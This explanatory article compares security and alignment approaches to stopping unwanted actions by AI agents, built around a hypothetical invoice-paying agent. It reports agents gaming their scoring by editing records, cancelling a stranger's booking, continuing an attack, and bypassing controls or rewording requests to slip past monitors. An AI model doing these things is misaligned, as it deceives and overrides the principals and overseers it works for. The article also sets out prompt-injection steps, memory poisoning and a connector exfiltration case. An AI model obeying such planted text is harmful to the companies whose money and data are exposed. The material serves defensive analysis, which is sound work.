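# Security and alignment in preventing unwanted actions by AI agents

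## What is an unwanted action, and what do security and alignment each try to prevent?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions through tools, with some freedom to choose which. Companies use agents to send messages, write and run code, change records and move money. Sometimes an agent takes an unwanted action, one that the people it works for would have stopped if they had foreseen it. Two fields of research, computer security and alignment, try to prevent such actions. Computer security began with the problem of people trying to make a computer do what its owner forbids. Alignment research deals with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or uses methods that its developers or users did not intend. The two fields use some of the same words in different senses.

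### The parts of an agent

In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (January 2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says that an agent system needs at least one generative AI model and "scaffolding software" that gives the model its tools. Larger systems contain several sub-agents and more software to coordinate them.

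The model only produces text, and the scaffolding acts on that text. The scaffolding first gives the model the task, a list of tools and any material the task involves. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the scaffolding carries it out and returns the result as more text. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the scaffolding stops it. The tools also need credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and account permissions that give access to mail servers, databases and bank accounts. A payment request from the agent looks to the bank's computers like a request from whoever owns the credentials.

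A chatbot's wrong answer usually does harm only after a person acts on it, and that person has a chance to notice the error first. An agent can act without giving anyone that chance. NIST restricted its request to systems whose actions make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself", and noted that companies can run such systems with little or no human oversight. It also asked how much progress anyone has made in undoing an agent's unwanted actions. Some changes, such as a label on an email, are easy to reverse, but a bank transfer often is not.

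Suppose a manufacturer runs an agent that reads suppliers' emails, checks each invoice against the orders and deliveries in the accounts, and prepares payments. Payments up to $10,000 go out at the end of the day, and larger ones wait for a member of the finance staff. The manufacturer is the agent's principal, meaning the person or organization on whose behalf an agent acts and whose wishes count.

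Now suppose the agent sends $8,000 to the wrong account. The bank statement looks the same whether a fraudster steered the agent with an email, the agent misread a digit, or training left the model with a habit of clearing the queue by whatever means work.

### What security protects

Security specialists have long sorted violations by what happens to the information. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, lists unauthorized release, unauthorized modification and unauthorized denial of use. These violations damage what are now called confidentiality, integrity and availability, respectively. The invoice agent could damage confidentiality by emailing one supplier's prices to a competitor, integrity by altering a supplier's bank details, and availability by flooding the accounts database with queries until nobody else can use it.

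A security policy is the set of explicit rules that define which actions and flows of information the system allows. For example, "No payment above $10,000 without human approval" restricts actions, and "Suppliers' prices never leave the company" restricts flows. The standard idea for enforcing such rules comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson complained that designers had only imagined a benign environment, so the existing controls were there "to contain accidents or errors". He and his panel worried about a malicious user with a legitimate account who writes programs to get around the controls.

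Their answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every requested action against the security policy before it happens. In Anderson's version, it compares each attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what the user behind that program may do. He set three requirements for the working mechanism:

- nobody can tamper with it;
- it runs every time, without exception;
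- it is small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

These requirements are demanding. Anderson applied them to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day. Most of it ran with the memory check switched off, which broke the rule against exceptions. Nor could the operating system itself qualify as the monitor. It and its supporting software came to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and penetration exercises had succeeded against it, so it was not tamper-proof either.

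A reference monitor for the invoice agent could be a small program that receives every payment request, checks the amount and payee against the policy, and approves or refuses the payment. If the agent can also reach the bank through a browser window that somebody left logged in, it can bypass the monitor, which then can't guarantee that every payment follows the policy.

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the security policy to hold. (Anderson used the term "security kernel" to mean the software portion of the reference monitor and access controls.) *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, includes the operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the reference monitor in this base, but excludes the language model. On this view, a model should be treated like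 an ordinary program, which may request anything but receives only what the policy allows. Training the model to be suspicious of odd invoices is still worth doing, but the security guarantee cannot depend on it.

Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions its task needs. The invoice agent needs access to purchase orders but not to payroll. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder justified this principle mainly as a way to limit the damage from "an accident or error", rather than from attackers. They also recommended separation of privilege, under which an action needs two independent keys, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise the information. Any of these three could lead to the wrong $8,000 payment, since an agent can err, an outsider can deceive it, or the model can turn out not to deserve its owner's trust.

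Security did not always cover all of this. The same paper's definition of protection excludes any feature that is useful only for preventing mistakes. According to the paper, a system full of such features may stop every careless user, but it would still be wrong to claim that it provides security. An "Are you sure?" warning box shown to an agent is one such feature. Security engineers count a control only if it holds against someone who is trying to get past it.

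### What alignment tries to get right

A model acquires its aims through training rather than from code that developers write line by line. The model produces outputs, a scoring procedure rates them, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score is the developers' attempt to measure the intended aim, which is what they had in mind for the model. The learned aim is the tendency that training actually produced. It can differ from the intended aim because the score measured the wrong thing, or because the model picked up a habit that happened to score well in training but doesn't serve the intended aim in use.

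Reward hacking is earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, the developers of the invoice agent might score it by the share of invoices that match their purchase orders at the end of the day. The agent can raise that share by querying every discrepancy with the supplier or, more quickly, by editing the purchase orders. If the scoring procedure does not distinguish between these methods, training rewards both.

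A closely related term is specification gaming, which Liming Zhu, a research director at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, defines as "achieving the measurable objective while defeating the purpose of the task". He describes a personal assistant that a user in Australia asked to book gym classes. The gym's software showed booking limits to human visitors but did not enforce them, so the agent booked further ahead than the limits allowed. When the user asked to move up a waitlist, the agent cancelled a stranger's reservation. Zhu's brief account does not establish what in the model's training caused this, but it shows a common pattern in which an agent pursues the user's exact goal by means the user did not choose. Researchers use the term instrumental goals for intermediate goals, such as gaining access or resources, that a system adopts along the way. A system can pursue these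 only because they help with its task, such as booking a class, without seeking power for its own sake.

An unwanted action can come from a lack of skill or from a bad aim. An agent that reads "1.250" on a German invoice as 1.25 instead of 1,250 will underpay, even though it is trying to pay the right amount. An agent that edits purchase orders to make them match the invoices is doing what it set out to do, but nobody wanted that. A rough test is to ask whether more skill would fix the problem. A better document reader would prevent the underpayment, but it would make the second agent's edits more convincing.

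The test works less well on real cases, where people see the action and have to guess at the rest. An agent that alters a purchase order, for example, might have wrongly believed that the order was out of date. CSIRO's Zhu mentions cybersecurity evaluations, reported by Anthropic, in which agents had been told they were in a simulation but had access to real systems by mistake. In its reasoning, one model noted signs that it might be on the open internet, but it concluded that the targets could still be part of the exercise and continued the attack. The action alone doesn't show whether this was an honest error based on a false premise that the operators had supplied, or a conclusion that training had inclined the model towards because it let the task continue.

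### Unauthorized and unwanted

An action is unauthorized if it breaks a stated rule about what the agent may do. It is unwanted if the principal would reject it once they understood it. An action can be either one without being the other, as the invoice agent can illustrate.

| | The company would accept it | The company would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks no stated rule | The agent pays a $4,000 invoice that matches the order and the delivery. | The agent pays a $9,000 deposit to a supplier that, according to another email in the mailbox, went bankrupt that morning. |
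| Breaks a stated rule | A plumber who is not on the list of approved suppliers repairs a burst pipe overnight, and the agent pays the $600 bill. | An email asks for new bank details. The agent changes them, which only staff may do, and pays a fraudster. |

Even a perfect reference monitor would allow the payment to the bankrupt supplier, because the amount is under the limit and the payee is on the list. It would also allow an agent to split one $18,000 invoice into two payments of $9,000 if whoever wrote the rule thought only of single payments. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that enforcing a policy does not establish that the policy captures what the users meant, and that verifying this remains an open research problem.

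The plumber's bill looks harmless by comparison, and here a strict rule has a drawback, because the monitor would have blocked a payment that the company wanted. But such cases may be rarer than they seem. A company may prefer an agent that always follows the list, even when an exception would be sensible, because it cannot audit an agent that grants its own exceptions. If so, the company would not want the agent to make the payment after all, even if the bill was fair.

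*The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, points out that an account can have permission to use a tool even when the task does not authorize every use of it. For example, a purchasing agent may be authorized to compare offers but not to place an order. A task's scope is the set of systems, data and kinds of action that it authorizes. Credentials often permit actions outside a task's scope, and written rules seldom cover everything the principal cares about.

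Older security writing does not always draw these lines. Saltzer and Schroeder used "unauthorized" to mean contrary to the desire of the person who controls the information, and only "possibly" contrary to the constraints that the system enforces. That is close to what "unwanted" means here. Their mechanisms, though, could only compare requests with recorded permissions, so they could check only for actions that were unauthorized in the narrower sense of breaking the system's constraints. They also used "principal" for any entity to which a computer system grants authorizations. By that definition the invoice agent's own account is a principal, whereas in discussions of alignment the principal is the company.

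### Whether misalignment is a security problem

In its request for information, NIST sorted the risks that come from the model itself into three classes. It set aside weaknesses that agents share with all software, such as faulty login mechanisms.

1. Adversarial attacks, during training or in use. Attackers can poison the data from which a model learns. They can also use indirect prompt injection, planting text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. An invoice with a hidden line about where to send the money would be an example.
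2. Models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that somebody put there on purpose. A backdoored invoice model might approve any bill that contains a certain phrase.
3. Uncompromised models whose behavior still threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability. NIST's examples are models that "exhibit specification gaming or otherwise pursue misaligned objectives". The agent that edits purchase orders belongs here, since it destroys the integrity of the accounts without any help from outside.

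NIST, a US standards agency, brought misalignment into an official definition of security risk by including a class for uncompromised models. Risks in this class do not require an attacker. The document carries limited weight, since it is a non-binding set of questions and mentions misaligned objectives only as an example in parentheses. The class is also limited in what it covers. The deposit to the bankrupt supplier cost the company $9,000, but it leaked no secret, falsified no record and locked nobody out, so it is hard to see it as a security failure even on NIST's terms.

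*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) argues for keeping the fields apart. It assigns unintentional system failures and alignment problems to safety, and intentional adversarial actions to security. It argues that safety needs testing and ethical alignment, while security needs models of the adversary and cryptography, and that a clear boundary helps funders decide what they are paying for. This division makes sense for easy cases such as a misread decimal point, where studying attackers' budgets and motives would not help. It fits a misaligned agent badly, because the agent may look for ways around each obstacle much as an intruder would, even though no outsider intends harm.

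On October 16, 2026, three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published voluntary incident-handling practices for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define an "SI control incident" as significant uninstructed actions by agents that compromise the operator's "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". (SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains.) Unauthorized financial transactions are one example. The word "implicit" extends the definition past written rules toward what the operator wanted. "Uninstructed" excludes anything that an adversary directed, so the agencies do not treat prompt injection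 or a deliberate backdoor as the primary cause of a control incident. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans a similar division in its general guidance on incidents, with one part for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and possibly another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

The January and October documents conflict less than they seem to, because they apply at different times. Before a payment is sent, its cause hardly matters, because a monitor that refuses transfers to unknown accounts will refuse them whatever the cause. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore applies its requirements to manipulation, model error and misaligned objectives alike. After the $8,000 is gone, the cause determines what to fix. If a planted sentence caused the transfer, the company has to find out who planted it and what else that person sent. If the agent departed from its task unprompted,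 other agents built on the same model may do the same, and the October practices, as National Law Review summarizes them, call for pausing those agents too.

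## How does a threat model change when the software chooses its own actions?

A threat model describes what an organization wants to protect, from whom, where trouble could enter, and which parts of the system are assumed to be trustworthy. Security teams write one before they choose defenses. The invoice agent's threat model is easiest to understand when compared with the one for an ordinary program that does the same job.

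### The same job with and without a model

Suppose the manufacturer had bought a conventional invoice program ten years ago. Programmers wrote every step in advance. Suppliers enter an order number and an amount in a web form, and the program looks up the order and the delivery. It adds matching invoices of up to $10,000 to the day's payments and sends the rest to the finance staff.

The assets are the company's money, the suppliers' bank details and prices, and the accounting records. The likely adversaries are a supplier who bills for goods that never arrived, an outsider with a stolen password, and a dishonest employee. They could get in through the web form, the staff login, the database or a tampered software update. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one, so checks belong there. This program has one boundary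 between the web form and the matching code, and another between the program and the bank. The company trusts the code between them. That code may contain bugs, but a programmer can usually reproduce a bug and find the line at fault.

Replacing the program with the agent changes every line of the model.

| | Invoice program | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Money, bank details, prices, accounting records | The same, plus the agent's instructions and stored notes |
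| Adversaries | Dishonest suppliers, intruders, dishonest staff | The same, plus the agent itself when it errs or pursues the wrong aim |
| Entry points | Web form, staff login, database, updates | The same, plus every email, attachment, web page and tool result the agent reads |
| Possible actions | Those the programmers wrote | Whatever the agent can put together from its tools |
| Source of authority | Settings that administrators fix in advance | Settings, plus requests from staff in ordinary language |
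| Trusted parts | Tested code, operating system, bank | Operating system, bank, and checks outside the model; researchers disagree about the model |
| Number running | One program, one queue | Many copies, which may share services and notes |
| Updates | Change known lines of code | Can change behavior everywhere at once |

The old risks all remain. A stolen staff password is as useful to a thief as it ever was.

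### Instructions arrive mixed with data

If a supplier types "please pay this twice" into the amount field of the web form, the program rejects the entry because it isn't a number. But if the same sentence arrives in an email, the agent reads it with the same model it uses to read instructions from the finance staff.

Agents need some of the instructions in incoming material, so stripping them all out would not work. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that an agent learns how to use a tool by reading its documentation. They also describe an agent asked to summarize one issue in a software project's issue tracker. It finds that the issue depends on another and summarizes both, which the user would probably welcome. In their view, whether an adjustment is welcome or harmful depends on where the new instruction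 came from and how far it changes the task.

They compare this with programs that load new code while running, as a web browser does on almost every page. Browsers manage the risk because they generally know which address a script came from, and they run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the script can reach. Agents have no dependable version of either protection. When an email and a manager's request appear in the same text, an agent can't reliably tell which one carries authority.

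The problem can also outlast the email. In its comments to NIST, Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, describes agents that save notes for later use. An attacker can plant a false statement for the agent to save, or the agent can save a mistaken inference. An invoice agent that noted in March that a supplier had changed banks might act on the note in June, when nobody has reason to check the original email. The threat model should therefore include the notes as both an asset and an entry point. Researchers have barely measured this risk. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark that tests attacks which build up over several sessions, though one person classified all the papers.

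### The list of possible actions is open

Testers can work through everything the invoice program can do. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), written for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, explains why nobody can do this for an agent. An agent's behavior comes from billions of numerical parameters, and the same input can produce different outputs. A company that deploys an agent therefore has to trust the agent's judgment as well as its execution.

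Removing permissions reduces the number of actions an agent can take, but the list of possible actions remains open-ended. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that has no access to email but sends a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. In another example from Anthropic, an agent that cannot open the personnel system works out salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage, all of which it has permission to read. Similarly, the invoice agent could write to a supplier without email by using the reference line of a bank transfer.

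Anthropic argues that NIST's existing guidance has no category for such cases. Its incident response guidance defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that endangers information or systems "without lawful authority", but the user gave the agent access to the calendar. All seven of the guidance's sample incidents begin with "an attacker". NIST's request for information includes a class for uncompromised models, but even that may not cover the salary example, which Anthropic believes involves no technical breach of confidentiality.

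### Authority shifts during the task

The developer of a phone app declares which permissions the app needs, and an analyst can check that list against the app's code. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an agent has no fixed purpose from which to declare permissions, and no fixed code to check them against. It acts on a request in ordinary language, which may change within minutes.

One example is a browser agent that has to post a comment on issue 745 saying that the work is finished. Under least privilege, it can only open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to comment, so the system should withdraw that permission. The safe method is to clear the agent's working text and derive new permissions from the new request alone, but then the agent loses what it has learned so far. If the system keeps the text,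 it has to derive the new permissions from material that includes the issue page, which a stranger may have written.

Ordinary requests are also vague. If the finance manager writes, "Clear the backlog before Friday," that may or may not authorize the agent to pay invoices with a missing delivery note. The manager probably never considered the question, so the threat model cannot assume that an answer exists for a mechanism to look up.

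Even a clear rule needs a place where software can enforce it. A monitor that sees only mouse clicks can't easily distinguish a payment from a search. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a research system that instead checks the messages the browser sends to a website, because these show what an action means whichever clicks the agent used.

### The agent may test the boundary

When a conventional program lacks permission to open a file, it usually reports an error and stops. An agent may look for another way to finish the task, and much of its usefulness comes from this persistence. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, cites work in which agents with harmless tasks exploited software flaws, disabled security defenses and bypassed controls meant to prevent data leaks when they met obstacles.

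The threat model therefore has to allow for repeated attempts from inside the boundary. This matters most when the check on the agent is a language model. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a monitor that refuses unauthorized access 99% of the time, which leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, since a monitor that has refused a request once may keep refusing it. But an agent that rewords its request each time gets closer to 63% than an employee who gives up after two refusals.

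They add that in many current systems the model is in practice a central part of the trusted computing base. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes keeping the model out of it. The choice between these designs depends partly on how reliable training can make a model.

### Copies and updates

At the end of the month, the manufacturer could run fifty copies of its agent, with some reading invoices and passing their findings to others that prepare payments. Anthropic says that companies in regulated industries are already asking which permissions an agent should inherit when another agent hands it a task, and whether it may pass that agent's credentials to a third. It also warns that an agent will probably trust a report from a sub-agent more than text from a website, even when the report only repeats that text. But using separate copies can also limit the damage if the copy that reads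 untrusted material has no payment permissions.

Hayum and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gu and colleagues planted manipulative content in the memory of one agent in a network of a million. The content reached every agent within 27 to 31 rounds of random one-to-one exchanges. That is not much slower than the 20 rounds it would have taken if every affected agent had passed the content to a new one in each round, doubling the number affected each time (2²⁰ is slightly over a million). Real networks are less uniform, as Hayum and colleagues acknowledge, and few companies run a million agents that communicate at random.

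A programmer can fix a flaw in the invoice program by changing a few lines and testing the result, but Hayum and colleagues say that nobody can repair a model so precisely. They add that even after retraining, it is hard to confirm that the problem is gone in every context.

Changing an agent's model can also change how exposed it is to attack, even if its permissions stay the same. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 16 attacks on OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent, running on four different models. All 16 worked with Qwen 3.5, 11 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, nine with Gemini 2.5 Flash and five with GPT-5.5. The lower figures may understate those models' vulnerability, because the researchers did little to adapt the attacks in order to save money.

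Replacing an agent's model with a more capable one can increase the risk. Suppose an invoice agent has a tool for running small scripts, and its old model could only use it to add up columns. A more capable model might use the same tool to query the accounts database directly. The agent's permissions always allowed this, but nobody noticed because the old model couldn't do it.

### How far is an agent like a human insider?

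Companies already plan for employees who misuse the access their jobs require. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) calls the insider risk from AI models in US government agencies and contractors "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind. The official definitions it cites are based on authorized access and the harm an insider does with it, "wittingly or unwittingly". They do not require malice, so they would cover both mistaken and misaligned agents, except that they mostly refer to "a person".

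One of the memorandum's human examples is Terry Childs, an engineer with legitimate administrative access to San Francisco's computer network, who denied the city control over parts of it. Password checks offer little protection against a person or an agent that has been given valid credentials. An agent may also know the organization well. After reading two years of the finance mailbox, it could have a good idea of which managers approve payments without reviewing them.

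Separation of duties also carries over to agents. If the manufacturer requires a second person to confirm a supplier's new bank details, it can require the same when an agent proposes the change. But if another copy of the same model does the confirming, a sentence that fools the first copy may well fool the second. Confirmation is more reliable when it comes from a human or a fixed rule, such as a call to the phone number already on file.

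Guidance on human insiders can also reveal gaps in a threat model for AI. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares guidance from the UK's National Protective Security Authority with a risk analysis for RobotCorp, the company in its research exercise. The analysis covered sabotage by a scheming AI, meaning one that secretly pursues its own aims. It left out an AI influencing employees or helping an outsider reach the company's systems, risks that people who investigate human insiders would be unlikely to miss.

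The comparison starts to fail with deterrence, which Pistillo and colleagues do not discuss. An employee tempted to steal has to think about prison, unemployment and a damaged reputation. The company can limit the damage an agent does by revoking its credentials, but it would be rash to rely on the prospect of revocation to deter the agent.

Motives differ too. Investigators of human insiders look for debts, grudges and divided loyalties, which tend to develop over time and leave signs. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that human insider threats depend on motivation and limited attention, while an agent can act under valid credentials for long periods without either constraint. An agent's behavior can also change within one task. It may handle a thousand invoices properly and mishandle the next because of one email, with no gradual warning signs for its supervisor to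 notice.

Insider-threat programs also rely on each employee being one person in one place. Logins from Ohio and Singapore within the same hour are a good reason to raise an alarm about an employee, but fifty copies of an agent might log in that way every night. *AI Security Priorities* describes agents as combining "the hard parts of both" insider and outsider threats, because they have the broad access of staff and can act at a scale that overwhelms labor-intensive checks on insiders.

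Testing a model before it starts work is the closest equivalent to a background check. Pistillo and colleagues recommend this, along with continuous monitoring and further controls in case the tests miss something. They caution that misbehavior in an artificial test doesn't establish that a model will misbehave in use. Good behavior in a test doesn't guarantee good behavior in use either, and an update can replace the model that passed. The phrase "functionally indistinguishable" fairly describes the damage an agent could do, but it doesn't help much in choosing defenses.

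### How far is an agent like an untrusted program?

An operating system can run untrusted programs and deny them access to a file regardless of the motive behind the request. Pirch and colleagues compare AI agents to such a system in detail. The language model corresponds to an untrusted user, and the software that runs the model corresponds to the kernel, the core of an operating system that controls access to files and hardware. Tools correspond to the requests that programs make to the kernel, and the text the model is working from corresponds to memory.

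One study looked for nine kinds of operating-system protection in four open-source agents. OpenClaw is designed for broad functionality, IronClaw for security, and Nanobot for a small code base. Nvidia's NemoClaw adds controls around OpenClaw.

| Protection in an operating system | What Pirch and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Programs reach files and devices through a narrow, fixed interface | NemoClaw restricts file access and hides credentials from the agent, but still accepts arbitrary new tools. |
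| Each running program has its own memory (process isolation) | Absent from all four. Successive tools share the same text. |
| A sandbox limits what a program can see and reach | NemoClaw confines the whole agent, and IronClaw confines tools it calls directly. Nanobot's sandbox is off by default, and OpenClaw uses none by default. |
| Each application has its own permissions | Limited. IronClaw has four coarse permissions. |
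| Filters restrict network traffic | NemoClaw filters connections, and IronClaw limits tools to listed addresses. |
| The core uses a language that prevents memory errors | IronClaw's core is in Rust, a language of this kind. |
| The trusted core is small | Nanobot's core loop is under 6,000 lines. |
| Programs cannot rewrite the logs | Most agents keep simple log files that a malicious tool can overwrite. |
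| The processor refuses to run data as code | No reliable equivalent exists for language models. |

The researchers then tested whether the protections held. They ran each agent in its own virtual machine, restored the machine to a clean state before every test, and monitored file and network activity from the operating system instead of relying on the agent's own reports. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. With Qwen 3.5 as the model, all 16 attacks succeeded against OpenClaw, 11 against NemoClaw, and seven each against IronClaw and Nanobot. Four of the attacks did not apply to IronClaw, and one did not apply to Nanobot.

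NemoClaw puts the whole agent in a sandbox, which stopped four of the five attacks in the sandboxing group. Inside the sandbox, though, one user could still read and alter another user's information. None of the four agents prevented one user from extracting another's secrets or an attacker from using the agent to message strangers.

Changing the model affected only one of IronClaw's results. GPT-5.5 would return another user's secret only in redacted form. OpenClaw's results varied far more, with successful attacks dropping from 16 to five. This is probably because IronClaw's protections are mostly in its code, while OpenClaw relies heavily on the model to refuse. Pirch and colleagues conclude that the choice of model has "negligible impact on a substantial part of the attacks tested", which understates its effect on OpenClaw. But no model stopped every attack, so their argument for protections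 outside the model still holds.

The study covers one agent of each type, mostly with recommended default settings, and leaves out hosted coding assistants, whose makers control the environment more tightly. It is good evidence of what a typical user of these open-source agents was running in spring 2026, but weaker evidence of what a careful security team could build.

The comparison works best for files, credentials and network connections, where software can refuse a request without understanding the task. It works less well for process isolation. Two ordinary programs can keep separate memories and pass each other only a result, but the invoice agent is useful because it can consider an email, an order and a delivery note together, and the email may contain the planted instruction. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool only the data it needs and labeling text by origin. They think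 this is feasible, but they found no deliberate attempt to isolate data this way in the agents they studied.

### What commenters told NIST

*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-5, summarizes the responses to NIST's January request. Commenters widely agreed that agents bring new security threats, that worries about security are holding back adoption, and that established security principles and practices still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to provide implementation guidance, help organizations share information and promote standards. The commenters chose to respond, so they are not a random sample, and some of them sell security products. Still, the operating-system study also suggests that established practices apply but need adapting, since some familiar protections worked once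 the agents had them and others had no ready equivalent.

The agreement leaves mostly unspecified what the adaptation should be. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, says in its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) that conventional controls can govern an agent's environment and tools but were not designed for the risks posed by the model and the software built around it. It therefore wants to combine fixed rules with defenses that can reason about a situation. *Securing AI Agent Systems*, the Technology Policy Institute's summary of the filings, reports that the Forum and several security companies argue for at least one fixed layer of enforcement outside the model.

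A large group of commenters, including the identity-management company Okta, wants each agent to have its own verifiable identity and narrowly limited authority. Ericsson calls agents "new insiders" and would place them under zero trust, an approach that doesn't allow a request merely because it comes from inside the network. NIST's cybersecurity center received so many comments on agents and zero trust that it planned to discuss both further before revising its guidance (NCCoE, 2026).

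## How can outsiders make an agent act against its principal?

The invoice agent already has the manufacturer's bank credentials, so an outsider may be able to take the manufacturer's money by getting the agent to use them, without stealing them. Programmers ran into this problem long before language models existed, and the standard account is about a compiler in the 1970s.

### The confused deputy

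Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, which turns code into a program the machine can execute, and name a file where it would write debugging information. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory called SYSX, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records.

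One customer named the billing file as the output file for the debugging information. The customer did not have permission to change that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the request, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. Customers lent it their own permissions when they ran it, and Tymshare gave it a separate permission for the statistics. When the compiler opened a file, it had no way to specify to the operating system which permission to use. A confused deputy is a program like this one that can be tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. The underlying weakness is ambient authority, meaning permission that applies automatically to every request a program makes, no matter who prompted it.

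Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found problems with each. If the compiler refused to write to SYSX, it would block people with a legitimate reason to put files there. If it refused the billing file by name, somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare later let programs specify which of two authorities they were using, but some programs soon needed more than two.

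He preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify one object and grant permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of typing its name. Customers who can't write to the billing file have no capability for it, so they can't trick the compiler into writing to it.

The invoice agent also has ambient authority. The company's credentials apply to every request it makes, whether the finance manager or a sentence in a supplier's email prompted it.

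The agent is in one respect harder to protect than the compiler, because an outsider can influence it through anything it reads. Tymshare's customers could misdirect the compiler only by typing a file name, so a programmer could at least find the places in the code where the file name mattered.

### How an email becomes an instruction

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, says he coined the term "prompt injection" for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text in a model's input. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which users try to get a model to say something its developer forbids. He complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as a problem of embarrassing chatbot answers. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves text where the agent will find it, rather than communicating with the agent directly.

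With the invoice agent, an attack could go like this:

1. A fraudster sends an invoice that appears to come from a real supplier. The attachment contains text about where future payments should go. The text may be invisible to a human reader, or it may look like ordinary correspondence.
2. The scaffolding fetches the email during the day's work and adds it to the model's input, along with the finance staff's instructions and the list of tools.
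3. The model writes its next output on the basis of all this text. If the attack works, that output is a request to change the supplier's bank details.
4. The scaffolding carries out the request with the company's credentials. Only staff are supposed to change bank details, but the database accepts the change because nobody built that rule into the agent's permissions.
5. The agent pays the invoice and writes its daily summary. If the planted text influenced the summary as well, the finance staff see a routine payment.

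SQL injection looks similar. In this attack, a visitor to a website types a database command into a form, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterized queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models may never have a fix equivalent to the one for SQL injection. A model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text it has received, and it has no separate channel for commands. Developers can make attacks harder by marking incoming material as data or training the model to give it less weight, but these methods add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that lacks one. He therefore calls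 language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises companies to limit what a successful attack could do.

He recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule that came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A supplier can't edit its own bank details in the manufacturer's database, so an agent that has just read the supplier's email shouldn't be able to either. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the agent from doing its job, because a supplier can't pay its own invoices. A person or another program that had not read the email would have to make the payment.

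### Attacks that outlast the email

An attacker can also reach an agent through its stored notes, its add-ons and the messages it receives from other agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) examines how these routes combine.

An attack can persist in an agent's memory, because a false note about a supplier's bank remains after someone deletes the email it came from. The note can also include a condition, so that it takes effect only when, say, an invoice arrives for more than a certain amount. Until then the agent works normally and passes its tests. Matsuoka points out that one person can plant the text and another trigger it later, which makes an investigation harder.

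Add-ons expose the model to outside text before any email arrives. Companies extend agents with tools and "skills", which are packaged instructions for a type of job. A dishonest supplier can put instructions in the documentation that the model reads to learn how to use a tool. An add-on can also contain ordinary malicious code, which requires the usual defenses against malware. Replacing the model solves neither problem, because the add-on remains installed.

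Even a harmless add-on can give attackers an opening. Willison is particularly worried about the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, because it encourages people to combine tools from different sources. He cites a GitHub connector that could read public comments from anyone, open private code and publish changes, so an attacker could plant a comment instructing the agent to publish the private code, then collect it from a public page.

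When agents exchange messages, a compromised agent with few permissions can pass the attack on to one with more. Even if the manufacturer gives payment permissions only to copies that never read invoices, a copy that reads them can include planted text in its report to a copy that can make payments.

Studying each group of agents separately can also mislead a company. Suppose there are two groups, and each compromised agent passes the attack on to an average of 0.6 agents in its own group and 0.5 in the other. Within either group alone, the attack would die out because each compromised agent passes it on to fewer than one other on average. Across both groups, each passes it on to an average of 1.1 agents, so the attack initially grows. In Matsuoka's worked example, the corresponding figure is 1.092, and it falls to 0.381 when the company isolates agents from one another and limits what persists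 in their memory. These numbers illustrate the mathematics and were not measured in a real network.

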